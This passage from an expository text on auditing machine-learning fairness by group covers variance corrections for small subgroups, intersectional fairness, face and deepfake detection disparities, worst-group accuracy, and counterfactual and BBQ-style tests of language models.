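Analysts who test many groups often report only the difference between the best and the worst. Suppose a model is exactly 65% accurate for each of 20 groups, and the test includes 30 people from each. By chance, the highest measured accuracy will be about 81% on average and the lowest about 48%, a gap of more than 30 points when the true gap is zero.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest difference, the ratio of best to worst, and the average distance from the mean. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and every summary overstated the true differences. The error grew as the number of groups rose and each group got smaller. A model could therefore seem less fair by language than by age only because the data contained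 more languages than age bands.

They recommend using the variance between groups, because its error has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. The corrected estimate is therefore:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. In the example of 20 groups, the observed variance and the amount subtracted would both average about 76 squared points.

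A confidence interval for this estimate requires a second correction. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic each time. Each new sample includes the chance variation in the original data plus more from the redraw, so the sampling variance nearly doubles. Lum and colleagues subtract both sources of variance. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of four cases, with 100 groups in each dataset. The table shows how often a supposed 95% interval contained the true variance.

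| True accuracy and group sizes | No correction | One correction | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

On the Adult census data, a model's true positive rate appeared to differ by race and by age based on the uncorrected intervals. With both corrections, the intervals included zero. This does not show that the rates were equal, since some groups were tiny.

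Another approach pulls each group's estimate towards the average, with small groups pulled the most. *MESD* (2026) gives the result from a group of *n* people a weight of *n*/(*n* + λ), where the analyst chooses λ, and gives the remaining weight to the average. It applies this to the stability of a model's explanations, but the arithmetic also works for accuracy. If λ is 100 and the average accuracy is 65%, a group of 30 with 45% accuracy would get an adjusted figure of about 60%. The adjustment removes much of the noise, but it also makes a real failure in a small group look milder.

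Picking out the worst group and then measuring its gap on the same data exaggerates the gap in a similar way. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) measured this exaggeration for clinical trials, where researchers look for patients whom a treatment harms. The estimated effects in the selected subgroup were 10% to 110% too large. After a correction, they ranged from 3% too small to 33% too large. With enough data, an analyst can avoid the problem by finding the group in one half of the data and measuring its gap in the other.

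Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats 20 separate groups equally, the chance that at least one will fail a test at the 5% level is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rare but real gaps harder to detect. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a less strict rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. They set this limit at 10% and applied the rule to 58 combinations of race, sex and age in the COMPAS data, looking for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average.

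Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, developed a faster method that does not need the bootstrap. In the COMPAS data, it flagged African-American men under 25 for a significantly higher rate of positive predictions. The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" when the interval for a gap contains zero. This is risky for small groups, whose intervals contain zero unless the gap is very large. Cherian and Candès instead certify an upper limit on the gap. For a small group this limit is high, so the certificate does not imply that the group is treated fairly.

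### Groups defined by several traits

A model can pass separate fairness tests for race and sex and still treat one combination of the two very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population that is half black and half white, with women making up half of each race. A classifier that labels every black man and every white woman positive, and no one else, labels half of each race and half of each sex positive, but no black women. The Gender Shades audit found a less extreme version of this problem in commercial image classifiers, whose performance varied most across combinations of sex and skin tone.

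Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few people or none. Nor can a model be fair to every conceivable group, since any imperfect model fails the group made up of everyone it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from protected traits, and they give less weight to small ones. For false positives, a model is fair at level γ if every such group *g* satisfies:

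Pr(in *g* and *Y* = 0) × |false positive rate in *g* − overall false positive rate| ≤ γ

The first factor is the share of the whole population who are in the group and do not have the outcome. For black defendants in ProPublica's table, the product is 0.249 × 0.125, or 0.031. For a group of 30 non-reoffenders, all of whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, it would be 0.003. Multiplying each product by the 7,214 defendants gives the number of false positives beyond what the overall rate would produce, which is about 224 among black defendants and about 20 in the small group.

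The weighting stops tiny groups from dominating the result by chance, but it also lets a model fail a small group completely. If γ were 0.01, the group of 30 would pass. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) found that no value of γ in the statistical parity version of the measure separated statistically detectable gaps from the rest in either the COMPAS or the Adult data.

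Kearns and colleagues turn the search for the worst group into a prediction problem, which avoids testing every group. If a program can predict whom the model flags from protected traits alone, its rule describes a group that the model treats differently. They proved that no fast method can be expected to work in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well enough.

Their training method alternates between two programs:

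1. A learner fits a model that balances accuracy against unfairness to the groups found so far.
2. An auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted violation, judged against the average of all the learner's models to date.
3. The learner adds that group to its list and fits another model.

The final classifier chooses at random among the models from all rounds. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on four datasets covering crime, law school, student performance and income. Models trained to equalise false positive rates on single traits often remained unfair to groups defined by combinations of traits. The new method reduced this unfairness with a mild loss of accuracy. However, the study measured fairness on the training records, so the experiments do not show that the reduction would hold for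 new people.

### Recent methods for sparse subgroups

Work from 2025 and 2026 deals more directly with groups too small to measure well. Ferrara and colleagues use the standard formula when each of the four relevant counts is at least 30. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method that starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. They also calculate when a test can detect a gap at all. If a model gives half the population a negative prediction, a group of 10 needs at least 9 negatives before the gap is detectable. If 90% of the population gets a negative prediction, the group must have at least 35 people, even if all of them get a negative prediction. In one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed 10-point threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while their test gave the same result every time.

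*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that requires fairness on each single trait and on combinations of traits shared by enough people. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, especially when there are many traits, but people in the excluded combinations are protected only on each trait separately. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaces the approximate auditor with an exact search that can guarantee finding the worst group in a dataset. Training often required adding fewer than 10 groups as constraints. The guarantee applies only to the records searched, so that group may rank worst partly by chance.

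*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, which it defines as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. By this measure, the Broward gap in false positive rates falls from 21.4 points to 18.2, and the gap among defendants rated higher risk is zero. The paper's training method, SAFER, mainly penalises gaps for which there is enough evidence.

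The researchers compared methods by log loss, a measure of prediction error that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. They considered only settings that at least halved the average unexplained gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS data, SAFER had a log loss of 0.625, compared with 0.634 for the best alternative, and three older methods never halved the gap. SAFER's advantage was larger on the Adult data, where the log losses were 0.383 and 0.411.

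On German Credit data, almost no gap was statistically detectable. SAFER's log loss stayed near 0.53 as the researchers increased the penalty. Without the evidence threshold, log loss rose to 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% probability, so penalizing gaps that might have been noise removed nearly all of the model's predictive value.

SAFER also gives little weight to real gaps in groups too small to provide evidence, as its developers acknowledge. A group may be small in the data because an institution has served it badly, and requiring proof of a gap before acting then adds to the group's disadvantage. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests testing whether a model performs well enough for each group, rather than equally well for all groups. This still requires data, but an institution could be required to show that the model performs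 adequately for a group before using it on that group.

### What to report

An audit report should include the four counts for every subgroup tested, along with each rate and its interval. It should also explain how the auditor chose the subgroups, how many comparisons they made, and how they corrected for that number. Groups too small for a conclusion should be included and marked as inconclusive. Ferrara and colleagues urge auditors to report every measure they tested, since an auditor could otherwise publish only the favourable ones. With the counts, a reader can calculate a different measure, combine small groups or apply a stricter correction. A reader given only a summary such as "largest gap: 12 points" can do none of this, and cannot tell whether the gap came from 3,000 people or 30.

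## Testing image and diagnostic networks by group

An analyst can use the same counts, rates and intervals to test a recidivism score or a deep network that reads photographs or medical scans. Whether a defendant counts as a reoffender depends partly on the police, but whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. A gap in accuracy between groups in face matching is therefore less likely to come from biased labels and more likely to mean that the network fails one group more often. Diagnoses fall between the two in reliability, because clinicians make mistakes and may make more of them with some patients.

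Image files also rarely record who is in the picture. A hospital can often look up a patient's sex and ethnicity, but for most photographs someone has to look at each face and assign it to a group.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to comparing skin types, because 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

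They grouped people by skin type because racial categories vary between countries and people in the same category can look very different. A dermatologist assigned each portrait to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard medical classification. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table shows the share of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017.

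| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Microsoft's program was right for 93.7% of people overall but only 79.2% of darker-skinned women, an accuracy gap of −14.5 percentage points. Its error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women, compared with 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, so testing by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem.

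The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces given a particular label that were labeled wrongly. But Microsoft's and IBM's rates, weighted by the size of each group, average out to their overall error rates. The rates must therefore be the share of people in each group who were misclassified, and the paper seems to have swapped its labels for positive predictive value and true positive rate.

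Differences in image quality could not fully account for the gap, although the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting. Among these portraits, the programs misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker women and at most 1.6% of the lighter men. Skin colour itself might not be the cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not describe.

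The labels in this test were also less certain than those used in face matching. The researchers judged each person's sex from their name, title and appearance, and the companies did not say whether their programs were meant to detect sex or gender identity.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition algorithms decide whether two photographs show the same person. Gender Shades did not test them, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most performed differently across demographic groups.

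Face recognition systems have since become much more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), they make about one error in 1,000 attempts under good conditions. They still make more errors on women than on men and on black people than on white people, and many also do worse on East Asian people. The report defines a system as biased if it makes more errors on a group than on the general population, which is the same as an accuracy gap.

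Face recognition is much less accurate on surveillance images, where gaps between groups are harder to measure and may be larger. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of black people, had followed a false match. Police decisions also contributed. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin on the basis of a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail.

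NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of algorithms with tables from March 2025, separates two kinds of error. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. To compare false matches across groups, NIST sets each algorithm's cut-off so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then groups people by combinations of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and divides the highest group rate by the lowest, a comparison that suits errors this rare.

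Such small rates matter when police search a large collection of photographs. If a program compares a suspect's picture with pictures of 10,000 other people of the same sex, age band and region, at a rate of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 26%. For a group with ten times that rate, the chance is 95%.

The two errors also have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches vary by group even when the photographs are excellent, perhaps because the developer trained the algorithm on few people from some groups. Better lighting at a border checkpoint could therefore close a gap in missed matches without narrowing the gap in false matches.

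Progress is clearer in age-estimation software. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms submitted to NIST by May 2026.

### Misleading cues and worst-group accuracy

A network learns to use whatever cues reduce its average error in training. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a network that tells cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand, and of networks that appeared to recognise pneumonia but relied on marks that particular hospitals add to their X-rays. Such cues work for most of the data, so overall accuracy stays high even though the network fails on exceptions such as cows in deserts.

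Researchers look for this kind of failure with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model serves least well. Its meaning depends on how they define the subgroups, and studies of misleading cues usually define them by both a trait and the correct answer, as in "cows on sand". COMPAS's worst-group accuracy is 63.8%, for black defendants, if we divide the Broward defendants only by race, and 52.3%, for white defendants who reoffended, if we divide them by race and outcome. Including outcome makes the measure sensitive to unequal error rates.

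### The benchmark of 2023

In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. The baseline was ordinary training, which minimises average error. In the main comparison, no method had group labels for training or for choosing between models. Ordinary training averaged 59.9% worst-group accuracy across the datasets. The best method averaged 66.2%, but several did worse than ordinary training, including one at 52.9%.

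A network's earlier layers turn an image into a set of features, and its final layer turns the features into an answer. Yang and colleagues rebalanced each part separately by giving rare groups or classes more weight, and found that the change in worst-group accuracy depended on what was wrong with the training data.

| Problem in the training data | Rebalancing the features (points) | Rebalancing the final layer (points) |
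|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue accompanies the answer | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| One answer is rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| One trait is rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| A trait is missing altogether | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When a cue is misleading or an answer is rare, the network has usually learned useful features already, but its final layer gives them the wrong weights, which is fairly easy to repair. Rebalancing the final layer does not help when the training data contain few people with a trait, and neither repair helps when they contain none. Protected groups are often scarce or absent in training data, so the methods worked least well on a problem that matters a great deal for fairness. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

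#### What higher worst-group accuracy can cost

Yang and colleagues found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest positive predictive value of any class. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 20 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 healthy patients. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, and 51% of the patients it flags are ill. A second model detects 40 and wrongly flags 190. Its worst-group accuracy is 80%, but only 17% of the patients it flags are ill. The second model may be better for screening but worse for deciding whom to operate on, and a report that gives only worst-group accuracy would hide this difference.

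#### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on held-out data. If they chose by overall accuracy, they would pick the first model in the example, which is right for 95% of patients, over the second, which is right for 80%. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that choosing this way gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available choice. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the gap was 30.9 points.

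Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy lowered the result by only 1.8 points on average and 0.4 points on CheXpert. Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on the answer it gets right least often, such as "ill", and measuring it requires no information about patients' groups. It probably works because a model that does poorly on a rare answer tends to do so in every group. An auditor still needs group labels, since a model can be equally accurate on ill and healthy patients overall and miss far more illness in women than in men.

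### Results from 2025

To and colleagues replaced a network's final layer with 15 simple classifiers, trained on different samples of the data and penalised for resembling one another. If some classifiers rely on the background of an animal picture, others should rely on the animal. The researchers did not use group labels in the results below, which give worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Longer training with more varied images | Longer training plus the new method |
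|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Living17 | 48.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |

Waterbirds contains images of land and water birds, each against land and water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images belong to the rarest combination. Adding the new method to ordinary training alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.0%. Living17 is used to test models on types of animal missing from the training data, the problem on which the methods of 2023 had made no progress.

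On the X-rays, longer training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images accounted for 33.9 of the 35.1 points gained, and the new method for only 1.2. A study that compared its method only with the weaker baseline would have credited the method with nearly all of the gain.

On another dataset, NICO++, the new method scored exactly 50.0% in all three runs, and some earlier methods scored exactly 33.3% or 25.0%. These simple fractions suggest that the worst group has only a few test images, so the improvement may amount to very few more correct answers.

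### Summing the gaps in deepfake detection

A deepfake detector estimates whether a picture of a face is real or whether someone has made or altered it with AI. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FairReL*, focus on false positives, in which a detector flags a real face as fake. A standard detector called Xception did this more than three times as often to black women as to white men. Their main measure adds up every group's distance from the overall rate:

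summed deviation = Σ |false positive rate in the group − overall false positive rate|

The groups are combinations of sex and race, as annotated in an earlier study. Lu and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of images, FaceForensics++, and tested them on three others. They set each detector's cut-off score to catch 90% of the fakes in a held-out part of FaceForensics++, because a detector can narrow the gaps between groups by flagging fewer faces.

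The paper's own detector, FairReL, had an average summed deviation of 20.7 points on the three new collections, compared with 23.0 for PG-FDD, an earlier fairness method, and 22.5 for FairAdapter, another earlier method. The 10.2% reduction the paper reports is relative to PG-FDD's figure and amounts to 2.3 points.

The sum does not show how the deviations are distributed. Six groups each 5 points from the overall rate give a total of 30, and so does one small group 30 points away when the others match the overall rate. Lu and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the largest gap between groups in either false or true positive rates. For FairReL, this gap was 30.0 points on DFDC, the hardest of the three collections.

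The total also depends on the number of groups. DFDC has six and the other two new collections have four, so their totals are not comparable with DFDC's. In Celeb-DF, one of the two with four groups, white men make up 93% of the images, so the overall rate is close to theirs. Celeb-DF has only 30 images of black women, real and fake together. One more false alarm would raise their rate by at least 3.3 points, while FairReL's summed deviation on Celeb-DF is 10.1. Training the detector three times with different random settings changed the total little, but each run used the same 30 images, so this does not measure the uncertainty from having so few.

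The sum also doesn't show how many real faces a detector flags. On DFDC, FairReL caught 62.5% of the fakes, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and fake images, was 62.8%. It must have flagged about 37% of the real faces. Spreading those mistakes more evenly across groups would do little to help someone falsely accused of posting a deepfake.

### The largest gap in glaucoma diagnosis

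*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a network that handles both images and text, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They trained it on 7,000 images of the back of the eye and tested it on 2,000 others.

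One version added a penalty for unequal accuracy during training, and another gave patients from smaller groups up to ten times the weight. The published percentages fit a test set of 1,816 non-Hispanic patients, 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity, which gives these numbers of correct diagnoses:

| Training | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Unknown | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
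| Ordinary | 970 (53.4%) | 43 (56.6%) | 57 (52.8%) | 3.8 |
| Gap penalty | 971 (53.5%) | 44 (57.9%) | 56 (51.9%) | 6.0 |
| Reweighting | 965 (53.1%) | 41 (53.9%) | 57 (52.8%) | 1.2 |

Gu and colleagues present reweighting as reducing disparity by 69%. In the two groups that define the gap, the only change was two fewer correct diagnoses for Hispanic patients. The penalty seemed to make the gap worse because it added one correct diagnosis in the Hispanic group and removed one in the unknown group. The original gap was 3.8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, and each method had only one training run. Weaker and stronger penalties gave gaps of 2.1 and 2.0 points. Gu and colleagues attribute this irregular pattern to over-optimisation for Hispanic patients, but chance explains it just as well.

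The figure for the largest gap, even if reliable, would not distinguish missed cases of glaucoma from false alarms. A missed case can cost a patient their sight, whereas a false alarm usually leads to another examination. The gap also does not show how little use the network was to anyone. Gu and colleagues call the 50.15% accuracy of the version without glaucoma training near-random, and no version in the table reached 54%.

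They chose the measure partly because they mistakenly believed that equalized odds allowed an accuracy of 70% in one group and 90% in the other when both have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. A network with those rates is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80% in both groups, whatever their base rates.

### Gaps that vanish during training

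A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the rare cases, and this can make a fairness penalty useless. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 9,500 scans from group A and 500 from group B until it classifies all 10,000 correctly. The gaps in accuracy and error rates between the groups are then zero, so the penalty has no effect. But the network may have learned general signs of disease from group A while memorising many of the scans from group B. On new patients, it could be right for 95% of group A and 75% of group B.

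Penalties based on probabilities have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues penalised differences in the average probability given to the correct answer. As those probabilities approach 1 on the training data, the differences between them approach zero.

One remedy is to adjust the network on examples it has not already memorised. To and colleagues kept the features from ordinary training and fitted new final classifiers on separate data, where mistakes on rare groups were still visible. A fairness test also has to use images that were not used in training.

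Gaps between groups can also widen when a detector is tested on images from a new collection. Lu and colleagues tested the DAW-FDD detector, which uses a fairness penalty on its predictions. Its summed deviation across six groups was 13.2 points on unseen images from the collection it was trained on, but 43.3 across the same groups on another collection, DFDC. The plain Xception detector went from 16.8 to 48.9. The penalty still helped a little on DFDC, but a buyer who had seen only the 13.2 figure would have greatly underestimated the disparity there.

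In a more direct comparison, Lu and colleagues added a penalty on unequal predictions to Effort, the detector that FairReL builds on. The penalty lowered the summed deviation on the three new collections by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, while FairReL, which acts on the detector's internal features, lowered it by 5.8 to 13.7 points. Part of FairReL's method reduces group differences in an image's coarse patterns, which carry more information about skin tone and lighting, and interferes less with the fine detail that reveals forgery. Even so, FairReL's summed deviation rose from 11.0 points on its original collection to 38.4 on DFDC.

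### Levelling down

A gap between groups also closes if the better-served group gets worse, which is known as levelling down. Penalties on the gap encourage this, because lowering the best group's accuracy by a point reduces the penalty as much as raising the worst group's by a point. Gu and colleagues show that their penalty pushes down the probability of a correct answer for the best-served group. The ordinary training objective pushes it up, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two.

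The table gives each group's AUC on DFDC for three deepfake detectors built on the same type of network. Two of them, DAW-FDD and PG-FDD, include fairness training.

| Group | Xception | DAW-FDD | PG-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 61.1% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| Asian men | 60.7% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Black men | 60.3% | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| White women | 61.6% | 59.1% | 64.4% |
| Asian women | 59.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
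| Black women | 59.3% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Largest gap (points) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

DAW-FDD nearly halved the gap, but it ranked real and fake faces less accurately for every group, including black women, for whom Xception already performed worst. PG-FDD achieved the same gap while improving the results for every group. Fairness training can therefore narrow the gap without levelling down, but we can't tell from the size of the gap whether levelling down has happened.

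A change that lowers accuracy for every group can still benefit some people. Randomly relabelling Broward defendants to equalise the error rates would reduce accuracy for both races, but fewer black defendants who would not reoffend would be wrongly labelled high risk. Levelling down is harder to defend in diagnosis, because a wrong result for one patient does not help another. In the glaucoma study, seven patients lost a correct diagnosis because of reweighting, and no group gained any.

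Checking a change requires reporting each group's performance as well as the gap, before and after the change, with separate error rates where the two kinds of error do different harm. Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough. It cannot rise merely because the better-served groups get worse, but it can stay the same when they do. In the glaucoma test it was 52.8% both before and after reweighting, because all seven lost diagnoses were in the other two groups.

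## Testing language models by group

A language model is a deep network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A company can use the same model to sort job applicants and to write its emails. When the model sorts people, an analyst can fill in the two-by-two table and calculate every measure applied to COMPAS. An email may have no correct answer, no cut-off and no record of which group it concerns, so researchers use other tests for the model's writing.

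### Language models as classifiers

To get a risk score from a language model, an analyst writes each person's record as text and adds a question with fixed answers, such as whether the person will reoffend within two years. The analyst then records the probability the model gives each answer. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) advise using cases with known outcomes to correct these probabilities, which may fit the task poorly and shift with the wording of the question. They tested GPT-4o and three open models on the Broward data for statistical parity, equal false positive rates and equalized odds. Because sellers often keep a model's internals secret, they trained a small second classifier on the models' answers to meet the chosen criterion instead of changing the models.

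Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, compared error rates by race. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write 32 separate chains of reasoning about each Broward defendant and decide by vote. The descriptions included race, and some chains used it. One rated a 21-year-old with no prior charges high risk partly because he was black. Hall and colleagues trained another model to score each step of reasoning for fairness from 0 to 1, then weighted each chain's vote by its average score:

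weight ∝ exp(average fairness score / τ)

Hall and colleagues set τ, which controls how much fairness counts, to 0.2. The chain of reasoning that relied on race scored 0.70 for fairness and one that treated race as neutral scored 0.93, so the second chain's vote counted 3.2 times as much. Weighting the votes cut the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants by 25% to 75% while maintaining accuracy. With another model, Mistral-7B, it narrowed the overall gap in error rates compared with a simple majority vote but widened the gap in true positive rates. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer, so their method can miss a chain that uses race without mentioning it.

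A language model can also have group disparities that COMPAS did not. Downey found that COMPAS had similar error rates for women and men. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate than COMPAS on the Broward data, at 67.5%, but its true positive rates for women and men differed by 19.9 percentage points.

Evaluators need to check a model's accuracy before interpreting any gap between groups. The models in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) gave every Broward defendant the same prediction. Their accuracy stayed near 50%, and the lack of a gap between groups was not evidence of fairness.

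### Swapping names and group terms

When a language model gives advice or writes references, there are seldom outcomes to check. Testers usually run a counterfactual prompt test instead, changing only a name or group term in a prompt and comparing the two answers. The fair result is the same answer both times. If the answers are free text, the tester first has to reduce each one to something comparable, such as a yes-or-no recommendation or a rating of how hostile the wording is.

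In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 5,000 Broward records. They described each defendant once as white and once as non-white, with every other word the same, and asked three open models whether the person would reoffend. Each model answered both immediately and after writing out its reasoning. A "flip" is a pair in which the prediction changed with the race label.

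| Model | Usable pairs | Flips without reasoning | Flips with reasoning | "Yes" only as white | "Yes" only as non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 5,000 | 15 (0.3%) | 351 (7.0%) | 82 | 269 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,000 | 145 (2.9%) | 346 (6.9%) | 170 | 174 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1,430 | 4 (0.3%) | 179 (12.5%) | 63 | 116 |

The last two columns divide the flips that occurred with reasoning by direction, leaving out two Qwen3 pairs that also flipped without reasoning. QwQ and Qwen3 flipped almost equally often, but QwQ's flips mostly went against non-white defendants, while Qwen3's were split almost evenly. The same people appear in both versions, so the interval for separate groups does not apply. If *n*₁ of *N* pairs flip one way and *n*₂ the other, the difference in predicted reoffending is (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/*N*, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*N*.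 The difference is 3.7 ± 0.7 percentage points for QwQ and 0.1 ± 0.7 for Qwen3.

Pan and colleagues emphasise that reasoning created far more flips than it removed. But without reasoning, QwQ answered "no" to both versions of 4,981 records, so there were few flips to remove. Without reasoning, the DeepSeek model often refused to answer, so it has few usable pairs. An auditor should count refusals for each group, because they leave people out of the test.

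Some flipped decisions may have nothing to do with race, since any small change of wording can change the outcome of a close case. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) estimated this noise with 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. The study then swapped names or other signs of identity in invented cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. These swaps flipped an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 models, ranging from none for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.0% for Qwen3-32B.

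Basu and Chakraborty conclude that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective, but their evidence for any single model is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 100 of these pairs without a flip, which is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 3.7%. The invented cases may also be too easy. On 300 cases built from real Broward records, GPT-5.2 flipped more often than the average for the invented ones.

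COMPAS would pass a race-swap test because its questionnaire has no question about race, yet its false positive rates for black and white defendants differed by 21 points. A swap test changes only the race label on a record, while real groups also differ in prior arrests and the other information recorded. The measure that Pan and colleagues call "group disparity" has the same limit because it compares relabelled copies of the same records. Swap tests can detect whether a model's output depends on the race label itself, but finding unequal error rates requires comparing real groups.

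### Questions without enough evidence

Another kind of test gives the model a question that the accompanying text doesn't answer and counts a stereotyped guess as an error. The best-known example is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or *BBQ* (2021), a set of 58,492 questions. In one, two men enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the model has to say who was unable to understand the discussion. It can choose either man or "not enough info", which is correct because nothing in the story indicates who it was.

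A model could get all such questions right by always choosing "not enough info". BBQ therefore has a second version of each question, which adds a sentence that supplies the answer. A fair model should choose "not enough info" in the first version and follow the evidence in the second, whether or not it fits the stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) describes the four resulting measures, which are accuracy and a bias score, from −100 to +100, for each version. A bias score near zero is not enough on its own, because a model that chose answers at random would favour neither stereotyped nor unstereotyped answers but would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

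Strong models had nearly perfect scores on BBQ by late 2024. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, a swap test of decisions such as loans. Gemma-2 9B, a much smaller model, scored 0.95 to 1.0, so there is little room left on these tests to tell newer models apart.

Xian and colleagues note that OpenAI has nevertheless used BBQ to evaluate its GPT releases. They consider it unclear whether reducing this kind of bias makes a model's error rates more equal on a real task, because those rates also depend on the people being classified. Hall and colleagues provide some evidence that it can help. The fairness scorer they trained on reasoning about BBQ questions narrowed the gaps on the Broward data. But an employer cannot tell from a model's BBQ score how often the model will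 reject qualified women.

### Dialects and languages

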